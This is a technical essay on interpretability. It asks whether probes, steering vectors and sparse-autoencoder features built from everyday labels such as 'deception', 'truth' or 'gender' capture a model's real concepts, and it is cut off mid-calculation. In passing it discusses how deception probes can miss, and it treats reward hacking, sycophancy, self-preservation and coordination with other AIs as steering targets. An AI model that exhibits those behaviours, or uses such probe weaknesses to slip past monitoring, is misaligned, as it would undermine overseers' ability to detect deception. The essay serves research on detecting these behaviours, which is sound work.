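# Does a Concept's Everyday Name Pick Out the Concept Inside a Model?

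## What it means for a word to pick out a concept in a model

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks work. Much of its research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, starts from an ordinary word. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its user must find something inside the model to examine, and she usually searches for it using the word "deception". She collects texts that mention deception, or that people have marked as deceptive, and looks for what the network's internal activity has in common across those texts. But the model may contain nothing that corresponds to the word, because nobody gave it a list of concepts during training, and the concepts it learned need not match those of English.

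The model's concept of deception, if it has one, is an internal state that is active when deception is involved, whether or not the word appears, and that shapes the model's behaviour accordingly. A lie detector that instead responds to words about lying will miss lies that don't contain them. Similarly, a model that has lost the vocabulary of a dangerous subject may still have the knowledge.

### Tokens, activations and directions

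A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, and the vectors then pass through many layers. Each layer uses a mechanism called attention to move information from earlier tokens to later ones, then transforms each token's vector separately. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model predicts the next token from the last layer's vector for "in", so any information that points to Louisiana must have reached that vector by then. The list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation, and in real models it is thousands of numbers long.

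Researchers mostly look for concepts as directions among these numbers. The idea behind this, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model stores a concept as more or less of some fixed combination of numbers. A made-up case with three numbers shows the arithmetic. Let the vector for "nurse" be (3, 4, 5) and let g = (1, 0, 0) be a direction of length 1. The projection of "nurse" onto g is the sum of the products, 3×1 + 4×0 + 5×0 = 3, and it measures how far "nurse" extends along g. To remove g from "nurse", subtract 3 times g, which leaves (0, 4, 5). Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

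cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the same sum of products and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For "nurse" and g it is 3/7.07, or about 0.42.

Researchers in this field often use three kinds of tool. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Steering adds a vector to those activations while the model generates text, to change what it does. Unlearning is further training or editing meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. Each becomes a label-based intervention when a researcher builds it from a label, or from texts selected using a label.

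### What a researcher would have to show

Say a researcher has found a direction and wants to call it the model's concept of deception. There are four conditions to meet:

1. The state is present when deception is at issue and the word is missing, as in a story about a seller who winds back a car's mileage.
2. The state is absent when the word turns up without the concept, as in a travel guide to Deception Island.
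3. Altering the state changes the relevant behaviour, so that the model deceives more or less, or judges deception differently.
4. Altering the state leaves unrelated behaviour alone. The model's arithmetic and grammar should come through intact.

A probe can check whether the state is present or absent in the right places, but it can't show that the model uses the state. A survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), therefore recommends using probes to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the model. In the terms of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a vector that reliably pushes a model towards refusal or politeness is a control handle. Saying that the model represents refusal is a stronger claim, because it means that the vector corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation. Steering alone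 doesn't establish this, since a strong enough push might produce the behaviour through a process the model never uses by itself.

Philosophers have asked this question, mostly about brains, for longer than interpretability researchers have. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three widely accepted criteria for representation into tests on a network. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information for its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. The first criterion is the easiest to test, because a successful probe establishes it.

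To show that a model uses its information about a property, the researcher has to reduce that information, leave the activation "otherwise unchanged", and see whether the output gets worse. Reducing the information is hard because nobody knows how the later layers read the activation. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers and asks that the edit make every plausible probe for the property less certain. Leaving the rest unchanged is hard because one activation can carry several contents at once. In Harding's example, the language model BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher erases the information about singular and plural, the preference vanishes, and she concludes that BERT was using that information. But the edit may also have damaged the information about which word depends on which, and that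 alone could have caused the failure. Harding therefore also requires, as a control, that probes for every other property give nearly the same answers after the edit as before. Taken literally, this requirement covers infinitely many properties, and Harding expects researchers to relax it. In practice they check a finite list of things, so their evidence that unrelated behaviour survived covers only what is on the list.

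The criterion about misrepresentation is more contested. Harding includes it because representations should explain a model's failures as well as its successes. If BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because an internal state represents "waltzes" as a verb, correcting that state alone should correct the judgement. This test is demanding because indiscriminate damage to a network seldom improves its answers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, so a diagnostic list does not need it. The four conditions above do not depend on how this disagreement is resolved.

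Labels such as "truth" and "belief" have additional requirements. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should be accurate on matters where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that a sentence and its negation get opposite verdicts and a paraphrase gets the same verdict as the original. It should be uniform, so that the same way of reading it works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. And the model should use it in producing its output. A state can meet each of these criteria to a greater or lesser degree. They chose uniformity partly for practical reasons, because if researchers had to find the state again for every subject, it would be of little help in checking answers they don't already know.

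### Four ways to miss

The most basic failure is to detect the word instead of the concept. A home internet filter set to block "gambling", for example, might block a help page for addicts and let through a casino site that uses "gaming" and "wager". Researchers can make the same mistake with a model if they build a direction from the label's own tokens. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, first built directions for a concept such as "bicycle" from its name, inflections, aliases and translations. But the model's activations might not have expressed the concept along those directions, so the study built a second set by searching the whole vocabulary for the directions that best reconstructed the part of the activation specific to the concept.

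It is harder to notice that one has found a related concept instead of the intended one. A teacher who looks for lying pupils by looking for nervous ones will often be right, so she has little reason to change her method. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a case from their earlier work in which a published probe for whether a model takes a statement to be true scored over 80% on common facts. The probe had learned from statements without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probe had found something that matched truth on the original test set but not on the negated sentences. They add that better data can help only so much, because a usable test set has to consist of settled facts, and on settled facts "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online"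 and with "accepted by scientists".

Someone who gives up fast food to find out whether salt raises her blood pressure also cuts out a lot of fat and sugar. If her blood pressure drops, she learns something about the combined change but very little about salt. Steering vectors often carry the same risk. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a vector that improves one behaviour may also make the text less coherent or unintentionally activate a correlated feature. Harding's control condition is meant to catch this failure.

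The last kind of miss occurs when a model has more than one route to the same knowledge. If someone deletes a friend's number from their phone's contacts, the number is still in the call history and old messages, even though the contact entry did hold it and the phone did use that entry. A model may likewise hold knowledge in several places, or reach it from several kinds of question, so that an edit closes one route and leaves the rest. This also complicates the test for whether a model uses a state. If a researcher removes the state and behaviour does not change, the model may never have used it, or it may have used it but also had another route to the same knowledge.

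### Whether there is a single state to find

All of this assumes that the model has a single representation for the word to pick out. A model might instead track truth one way for geography and another for arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though no single belief-like representation. They cite some weak evidence that current models are like this, since the direction that separates true from false statements about cities differs between plainly worded and negated statements. The philosopher Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues on general grounds against expecting a network to have one vehicle or one format of representation. The same worry applies to unlearning. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a developer can drop a particular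 picture of Spiderman from the training data and retrain, but that "Spiderman" as a general concept is a pattern spread over many examples, with no contained piece of the model to find and delete.

Measurements of directions also support this view, though less strongly than they first seem to. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions for the concept of the model being evaluated by wrapping identical task texts in differently worded framings. Across ten open models, two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for two built from different wordings. This seems to count against the idea that the label fixes a direction, and Noël concludes that the direction belongs to the prompt more than to the concept. He adds that this result is about the measuring method and leaves open whether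 models represent being evaluated.

A low cosine between two directions is a warning sign that they may concern different concepts, but it cannot settle the question by itself. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector by which a model stores a feature and the vector by which something else reads it can be almost at right angles. This cannot happen if both vectors must have length close to 1, but whether trained models obey such a limit is an empirical question. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) goes further and suggests that the relations among a concept's representations in different contexts are what stays stable, which would make a single fixed vector the wrong thing to look for.

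The four conditions still apply despite this doubt, because a researcher can apply them to a group of directions, or to a rule for finding the right direction in each domain. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for this in the case of belief. If a model evaluates simple statements in earlier layers and compound ones in later layers, a method that predicted where to look would still count as uniform in their sense. But the doubt does mean that researchers can't treat the existence of a word as evidence that it refers to a single thing in the model.

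### Removing gender from word vectors

The best-documented early case involves word embeddings, which many programs used in the 2010s. These gave each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that occur near it. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied a set trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word. Simple arithmetic on these vectors solves analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", but it also produced the analogy in the paper's title.

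To repair this, they derived a gender direction from names for gender. They took ten pairs of words, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "Mary" and "John", subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and kept the direction that accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences. They also tested the pairs on lists of gendered words supplied by crowd workers. Classifying each word by which member of a pair it lay closer to gave the right gender in roughly 80 to 90% of cases. The researchers then removed the projection onto the gender direction from every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word was equally far from both.

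The three-number example shows what can go wrong. Let "she" be (1, 0, 2) and "he" be (−1, 0, 2). Their difference is (2, 0, 0), which scaled to length 1 is g = (1, 0, 0). Remove g from three occupations:

| Word | Before | After removing g |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (3, 4, 5) | (0, 4, 5) |
| receptionist | (2, 5, 4) | (0, 5, 4) |
| captain | (−3, −4, 5) | (0, −4, 5) |

All three words are now neutral along g. Yet "nurse" still has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with "receptionist" and 0.22 with "captain", and the sign of the second coordinate sorts the words into the same groups as the first did. Subtracting "he" from "she" could not have revealed this pattern, because the second coordinate is zero for both.

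Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that the real vectors behave like this. They took the 500 words with the strongest male lean and the 500 with the strongest female lean before the repair, and used a standard algorithm to sort the vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender lean with 99.9% accuracy before the repair and 92.5% after it. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original lean of 4,000 others, and its accuracy fell only from 98.25% before the repair to 88.88% after it. After the repair, "nurse" was farther from the explicitly female words but still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They wrote that the gender direction is "only an indicator and not the complete manifestation of this bias".

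One can object that both experiments score words by their original position along the he–she direction, so they recovered each word's earlier lean toward "he" or "she", which may partly reflect subject matter. Words about sewing sit together partly because they are about sewing. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep associations of that kind, and they had already described indirect bias, attributing 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. The clustering result doesn't show how much of the remaining 92.5% is gender and how much is sport and clothing. But the distinction hardly matters to someone who wants to prevent a hiring program from sorting applicants by gender, because the program can use either.

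In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used trained classifiers instead of word pairs to find the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier (one that multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results) to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats the process on what is left until no linear classifier does better than guessing. After ten directions taken from hand-picked word pairs were removed, a classifier could still tell male-leaning from female-leaning words with 80.7% accuracy. With ten learned directions removed, accuracy was 54.4%, and after 35 rounds it was 49.3%, down from 100% at the start. The method still depended partly on the name, since the he–she direction determined which words counted as gendered for training. A small neural network, which can combine the numbers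 in more complicated ways, could also still recover gender from the cleaned vectors with 85.0% accuracy.

Gender probably occupies fewer directions than the dozens to hundreds that Ravfogel and colleagues inferred from their result. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports comparable protection against linear classifiers from one well-chosen projection. In the toy example, the difference between "nurse" and "captain" is (6, 8, 0), and removing that single direction turns both words into (0, 0, 5). Removing the he–she direction failed because it was the wrong direction.

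*LEACE* (2023) proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest edit that equalizes these averages. It erased parts of speech from one layer of BERT by removing 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information readable. Because the edit is so small, researchers could erase a concept at every layer of a language model and still get meaningful output, which makes it possible to test whether the model uses the concept. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, erasing parts of speech raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69, so the increase came from what was erased. A cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24, so researchers who used only that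 method would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

The guarantee covers linear classifiers applied to a whole population. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to vectors computed from chest X-rays to hide whether a patient had a chest tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tube. They also proved that when two attributes tend to occur together, as a chest tube and a collapsed lung do, no edit can hide one from linear classifiers both overall and within each diagnosis without removing all linear signal for the other.

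## Building a direction from a word or from contrasted texts

Bolukbasi and colleagues could subtract "he" from "she" because every word in their set had one fixed vector. But a language model computes a different activation for "honest" in each sentence that contains it. A researcher who wants a concept vector, meaning a direction that stands for a concept, therefore has to choose a text to give the model, a token whose activation to use, and something to subtract. An activation reflects much more than the concept. After "Tell me about bread", it also reflects that the text is in English, that it is a request and that a reply comes next. Subtracting the activation for a similar text about something else removes what the two have in common.

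### Four recipes

The cheapest recipe needs nothing but the word. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used it to test whether Anthropic's Claude models can report a concept that a researcher has inserted into their activations. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about {word}", recorded the activation on the last token before the reply, and subtracted the mean for 100 baseline words:

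v(w) = h(w) − [h(b₁) + h(b₂) + … + h(b₁₀₀)] / 100

Here h(w) is the activation for the word w, and b₁ to b₁₀₀ are the baseline words. The recipe requires no written examples, and the same baseline activations can be reused for every concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used it for 500 concepts in the open model Gemma 3 27B. But the recipe suits "bread" better than "deception", because a model given the prompt "Tell me about deception" is about to explain deception, not to deceive someone.

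Template sentences come a little closer to behaviour. A researcher might ask the model to describe Paris as an honest person would, then as a dishonest person would, and repeat this for many topics. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's cancels the topic and the other shared wording, leaving the effect of the one changed word. The researcher then averages these differences or takes their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. Persona vectors, which represent character traits, come from similarly contrasted instructions. If a label has no obvious opposite, the second sentence can be neutral. *Latent Introspection* (2026), for example, paired requests to talk about a concept with "Please talk about anything". But because the prompt contains the label, the vector may capture little more than the word's presence.

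Contrastive activation addition can keep the label out of the text by pairing answers. The researcher takes n questions, each with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and averages the difference in activations:

v = (1/n) Σ [h(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − h(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

The question qᵢ is the same on both sides, and the answer aᵢ⁺ can be sycophantic without containing the word "sycophantic". But someone still used that label to decide which answer was which. If the answers are just letters, the vector may also partly follow the letters. Results from such vectors vary widely. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested difference-in-means vectors from multiple-choice datasets on Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 test prompts per concept. Steering raised the share of outputs with the intended behaviour by 38 percentage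 points for coordination with other AIs, 16 for sycophancy and 2 for a preference for quick rewards. They suspected that the vectors included irrelevant features of the training texts, and filtered these out. With the best of four filter settings, the gains rose to 26 points for sycophancy and 10 for quick rewards. However, a single prompt changes the result by 2 points, so reporting the best of four settings overstates the filter's benefit.

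Paired stories apply the same idea to longer texts. A researcher gives a language model a one-sentence description of a concept and its opposite and has it write many stories for each. The researcher then subtracts the average activation over one set from the average over the other. The stories cover many situations and need not contain the label. If each pair shares its characters and setting, the subtraction removes much of what is irrelevant to the concept. However, the label's meaning then depends on the model that writes the stories.

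All four recipes assume that the two sides differ only in the concept. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that they often also differ in length, syntax and answer format, and the vector then includes those differences. Sometimes the vector also fails to steer the model toward the concept. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) built vectors for 58 concepts from 64 pairs of passages each and dropped "xylophones" because its vector did not make the model talk about xylophones.

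### The other side of the subtraction

Suppose a model described emotions with two numbers, pleasantness and agitation. Let calm be (2, −2), excited (2, 2), gloomy (−2, −2) and anxious (−2, 2). The vector for "calm" then depends on what the researcher subtracts:

| Subtracted from calm | Result | What the vector measures |
|---|---|---|
| excited | (0, −4) | absence of agitation |
| gloomy | (4, 0) | pleasantness |
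| anxious | (4, −4) | both equally |
| average of gloomy and anxious | (4, −2) | mostly pleasantness |

All four results are vectors for "calm", yet the first two are at right angles. Something similar to the last row happens in real models. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) observe that a vector for calm, if measured against many other emotions that are mostly negative, largely follows the general contrast between positive and negative feeling. Its meaning also shifts when the list of emotions changes. They conclude that a label alone does not specify a direction, and that the unit to study is a concept paired with its opposite.

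The word recipe has no named opposite, so its baseline words do this job. Lindsey's list is mostly concrete nouns, many of them picturesque ("gondolas", "nebulae", "ramparts"), and it contains "butterflies" twice. Replacing the list would change every vector in the same way:

new v(w) = old v(w) + (old baseline mean − new baseline mean)

The difference between two concept vectors, such as those for bread and silver, therefore doesn't depend on the baseline. If a model names bread and not silver after an injection, that result plausibly depends on this difference and should hold with a new baseline list. Whether the model detects an injection might depend more on the part that all the vectors share.

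We don't yet know whether the published results would hold with different baseline words. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) used 50 baseline words, while *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) used 99, changed the prompt to "Here is a word:" and read the tokens of the word itself. But both also used other models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the list. A direct test would be to rebuild the vectors with new lists, keeping the model and concepts fixed, and check whether the same behaviour appears. If it disappeared, it depended partly on the original list, but if it persisted, something the lists have in common might still explain it. Longer lists would help only to a degree, because two large random samples of concrete nouns will have nearly the same mean, but a list of abstract nouns or verbs could have a different one.

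Even with a fixed list, a vector can contain more than its name suggests. Among the 500 vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the main axis of variation accounted for 18.4% of the variance. It almost coincided with a direction that favours tokens such as "facts" and "knowledge" over "confused" and "ambiguous", even though the vectors included unrelated concepts such as bread and orchids. Lindsey acknowledges that the concept vectors may carry unintended meanings, and recommends repeating the experiments with vectors from several recipes.

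A neutral prompt is also a contrast. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built vectors for Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and for act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. In three open models they recorded the activation after a request to decide a dilemma under one theory and subtracted the activation after a request that named no theory. One can write the two vectors as

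v(Kantian) = s + d and v(utilitarian) = s − d

where s is what they share and d is what separates them. The separating part made up only 5 to 8% of each vector's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 between the two. The shared part resembled the vector for a request to apply some unnamed ethical framework. In other words, the "Kantian" vector was mostly a vector for doing ethics by theory. When Xu and Sun steered with either vector, the Kantian and utilitarian scores of the answers moved alike, whereas asking for one theory in words raised its score and lowered the other's.

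The same neutral contrast did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one. It fails when the rival concepts differ from neutral in nearly the same way. One remedy is to subtract one theory's vector from the other's, which isolates d, but steering along that axis at the original vectors' scale was only about a tenth as selective as prompting.

Even after naming both sides of a contrast, a researcher still has to choose the examples. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) built two "correct minus wrong" vectors, each from 80 pairs of answers to questions. The model's probabilities agreed with the labels in one set and conflicted with them in the other. The two vectors pointed in opposing directions in the study's projection. This suggests that the vectors tracked which answer had the higher probability under the model, and that "correct" accurately describes only one of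 them.

### A thousand pairs of opposites

Scherbakov and colleagues tried to control these choices on a large scale. They chose 1,036 pairs of concepts relevant to AI safety, such as "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking" (getting credit for a task without really doing it), and described each contrast in a sentence or two. Two language models wrote stories in five languages and ten genres, with ten premises for each combination of language and genre. This produced 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, about 2 million in all, and cost roughly $500. Both sides of a pair used the same premises so that their stories would differ in little except the concept.

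The researchers ran the stories through six models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. For each story, they skipped the first 50 tokens and averaged the activations over the rest. To get the vector for a pair, they subtracted the mean over the opposite's stories from the mean over the concept's stories. Wrapping the stories in different prompts changed the vectors little, with average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 between them in Qwen3-8B.

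To find out how many stories a vector needs, they built vectors from small samples and measured two things. One was AUROC on new stories, which is the chance that the vector scores a random story about the concept above a random story about its opposite (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The other was the cosine similarity between two vectors from separate samples. The ranges are for the typical pair in three models:

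| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.39 to 0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985 to 0.997 | 0.91 to 0.93 |

Two researchers who each built a vector from a different set of eight stories per side would get similar classification accuracy from quite different directions. Good classification therefore does not show that the direction is settled, although a researcher who built only one vector and tested it only as a classifier could easily think so.

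The arithmetic of sampling error explains how both can be true. Treat each vector as the true difference plus a random error, and let r be the length of the error relative to the true difference. If the two errors are independent, the cosine between the two vectors is about

1 / (1 + r²)

A cosine of 0.43 gives r² = 1.33, so with eight stories the error is longer than the true difference. The vector still classifies well because the error is spread over thousands of dimensions and has little systematic effect on the scores, while the true difference pushes the two groups apart. Sixteen times as many stories should cut r² to about 0.083 and raise the cosine to 0.92, which is what the researchers found. With 500 stories per side, matched by premise, the cosine reached 0.994 to 0.995.

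Generating more stories does not remove a bias that all of them share. Vectors from one generator's stories classified the other generator's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998, but the vectors from the two generators had a cosine similarity of only about 0.87. Each vector was built from 500 stories per side, so sampling error can explain little of the difference between them. Most of it must come from how the two models write or the meaning each gives the concepts in its stories.

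Some concepts also need more stories than others. Truthfulness and lying, loyalty and betrayal, and goal alignment and goal misgeneralization were among the slowest 5% of pairs to settle in every model. Pairs settled more slowly when their two sides used similar words, although the label itself rarely appeared in the stories. Small samples are therefore least reliable for some of the concepts that matter most to safety research.

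Anyone with a smaller dataset can still check whether its pairs agree by measuring how closely each pair's difference lines up with the average difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that when agreement is low, different pairs give different directions for the same behaviour, so a single vector summarises them poorly. The distance between the two groups is a less useful check, since *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between that distance and steering quality across 50 behaviours.

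Scherbakov and colleagues also searched real text, sampling 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages. For each of the 1,036 pairs, they found at least one passage that another language model judged to express the concept clearly. This is good evidence that the vectors work outside invented stories, but the test is lenient because they checked only the 128 highest-scoring texts for each side, so they can't tell how many examples a vector misses. They also caution that a high score may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

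### Subtracted vectors and learned ones

A researcher can also let training find the vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector, which they added to Gemma 3 12B's activations on the codename "City 12345", and left the model's weights unchanged. The training examples gave distances and directions between City 12345 and other cities but never said that it was London. The researchers then tested whether the model could identify the city and answer other questions about it.

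The learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with vectors made by subtraction, which for London means averaging the activations for "London" over many uses and subtracting the activation for "City 12345". The subtracted vector is the obvious guess for what training should find, because adding it to the "City 12345" activation gives the average "London" activation. It also did well on the test in early layers. The detailed comparison comes from a related task with codenames for mathematical functions such as "divide by four". There, a learned vector was no closer to the subtracted vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Learned vectors trained from different random starting points weren't close to each other either.

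Two nearly unrelated directions can therefore do the same job. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a general reason. For a small push of strength α along v, the change in the model's output is approximately αJv, where J is a matrix that records how the output responds to each number in the activation. If some other vector u has no effect, so that Ju = 0, then

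J(v + u) = Jv

and steering with v + u gives the same output as steering with v. Since u can be long, v + u can point almost anywhere relative to v. The argument requires that such vectors exist and that the push is small enough for the approximation to hold.

They also compared the mean difference with a principal component, both computed from the same 50 pairs of prompts, for five traits in two models. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet classifiers gave similar scores to the texts that the two vectors produced. This experiment is weaker evidence than the mathematics because it compares the two sets of steered texts with each other, so two vectors that both did almost nothing would also get similar scores.

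One advantage of the subtracted vector for studying how the model represents London is that it comes from activations the model produces when it processes text about London. Training rewards any vector that yields the right answers, so the learned vector may only be a way to control the model's output.

### Labelling a feature after finding it

All these methods start with a name and look for a direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes it possible to work the other way round. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of numbers, most of which are zero at any one time:

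a = σ(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here x is the activation, a is the long list, σ is a function that sets weak entries to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each entry in the list is a feature, and its direction is the corresponding column of W₂. Training uses no labels or contrast set, so the method can find distinctions that nobody thought to name.

Researchers name a feature after finding it. A common procedure collects the texts that activate the feature most strongly and asks a language model to describe what they have in common. Another, the logit lens, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, and lists the tokens that score highest. The two methods can produce different names, because the first depends on which texts activate the feature and the second on which tokens the feature makes more likely.

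Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured this gap in two Gemma 2 models. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that also appear in its logit-lens list. Its output score measures how far the probability of the listed tokens rises when the feature is amplified on a neutral prompt. One early-layer feature responded strongly to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A later feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it at a suitable strength produced fluent sentences about hair. Few features scored high on both measures, and some of those had surprising effects. For example, amplifying a feature for "contact" made the model repeat "lenses".

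So a label can be right about when a feature is active and still mislead someone who wants to steer with it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested detection and steering side by side on two Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE features and trained the rival methods on 144 short texts per concept. For detection, the test set included texts that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model graded each output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and the overall score combined the three. These are averages over both models:

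| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The probe detected concepts as well as difference-in-means did but steered much less well, so good detection does not reliably predict good steering. When the researchers ignored the SAE labels and picked whichever feature best separated the training texts, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 (last two rows), but steering did not improve. For many concepts, then, the SAE had a feature better suited to detection than the one with the matching name. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAE's poor result to the labels, which tend to describe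 particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas.

The difference-in-means vector may include differences in style between two models, because GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts that contained the concept and the Gemma model under study wrote those that did not. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914, so high detection scores in this benchmark don't require much understanding of the concept.

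Labels on SAE features are still a useful rough guide. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) built vectors for 58 concepts from contrasted paragraphs and looked up the 16 SAE features that best matched each vector. At least one of the 16 usually had a relevant description. The labels are therefore good enough for finding candidate features to test, but too imprecise for picking a single feature by name.

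Choosing features by their effect on the model's output improves steering. Arad and colleagues reran the AxBench steering test on the larger model and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The average rose to 0.546 in one layer and 0.470 in another, which they describe as a two- to threefold improvement over the original results. But their own run without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter accounts for gains of about 86% and 21%. Each concept had only one feature, so removing a feature also removed its concept from the average, while the competing methods had to steer towards all 500 concepts.

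## Testing whether a direction follows the wording

Stories about people who admit a mistake contain more apologies than stories about people who hide one. A vector that separates the two sets might represent admitting error, or it might just respond to words such as "sorry". To help find out which, a researcher can measure how well words alone separate the texts, mask the words that separate them best and rebuild the vector, change how the model has to express its answer, and look for inputs where the concept varies but the vocabulary doesn't.

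### What words alone can do

A lexical baseline is a classifier that uses only the words that occur in a text. Scherbakov and colleagues built one for each of their 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, using the 200 English stories on each side. They turned every story into a list of numbers, one for each word or two-word phrase, with more weight on those that are frequent in that story and rare in the others. They built a vector from these lists by subtraction, as they had from the activations, and scored new stories by their projection onto it.

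The median AUROC was 0.986, and 92% of the pairs scored above 0.90. Removing 107 common function words such as "the" lowered the median only to 0.984. When the researchers shuffled the labels of a few pairs as a control, the score fell to about 0.5, the level expected by chance. The word "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one.

The vectors made from activations scored about as high as the lexical baseline. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because those vectors used stories in five languages, but they are close enough that this test can't distinguish a vector that follows words from one that follows the concept.

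The check is more useful for individual pairs. Words alone separated egoism from altruism with an AUROC of only 0.719, and truthfulness from lying with 0.834, because the two sides of these pairs use similar words in different senses. If a vector for truthfulness scored 0.98 on the same stories, the words could not easily explain that score. However, this baseline is simple, and a classifier with trained word weights might do better.

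### Masking the telltale words

If a vector depends on a few words, removing them from the stories and rebuilding the vector should change its direction. Scherbakov and colleagues tried this on ten pairs in the model Qwen3-8B. For each pair they found the 30 words most typical of each side and replaced every occurrence with a filler noun such as "place" or "thing". As a control, they replaced 60 other words in the same way. The table gives six of the ten pairs:

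| Concept | Cosine to original, telling words masked | Cosine to original, other words masked | AUROC from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| trust in government | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| empathy for the vulnerable | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| self-preservation | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| legalism | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| universalism | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| utilitarian push | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Eight of the ten vectors kept a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original. Scherbakov and colleagues infer that the vectors capture the underlying concept and not only its characteristic vocabulary.

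I would expect a purely lexical vector to pass this test too, and a simple calculation explains why.

 Suppose that a vector is nothing but a sum of contributions from individual words, all at right angles to one another. If masking removes contributions that make up a share f of its squared length, the cosine between the old vector and the new one is

√(1 − f)

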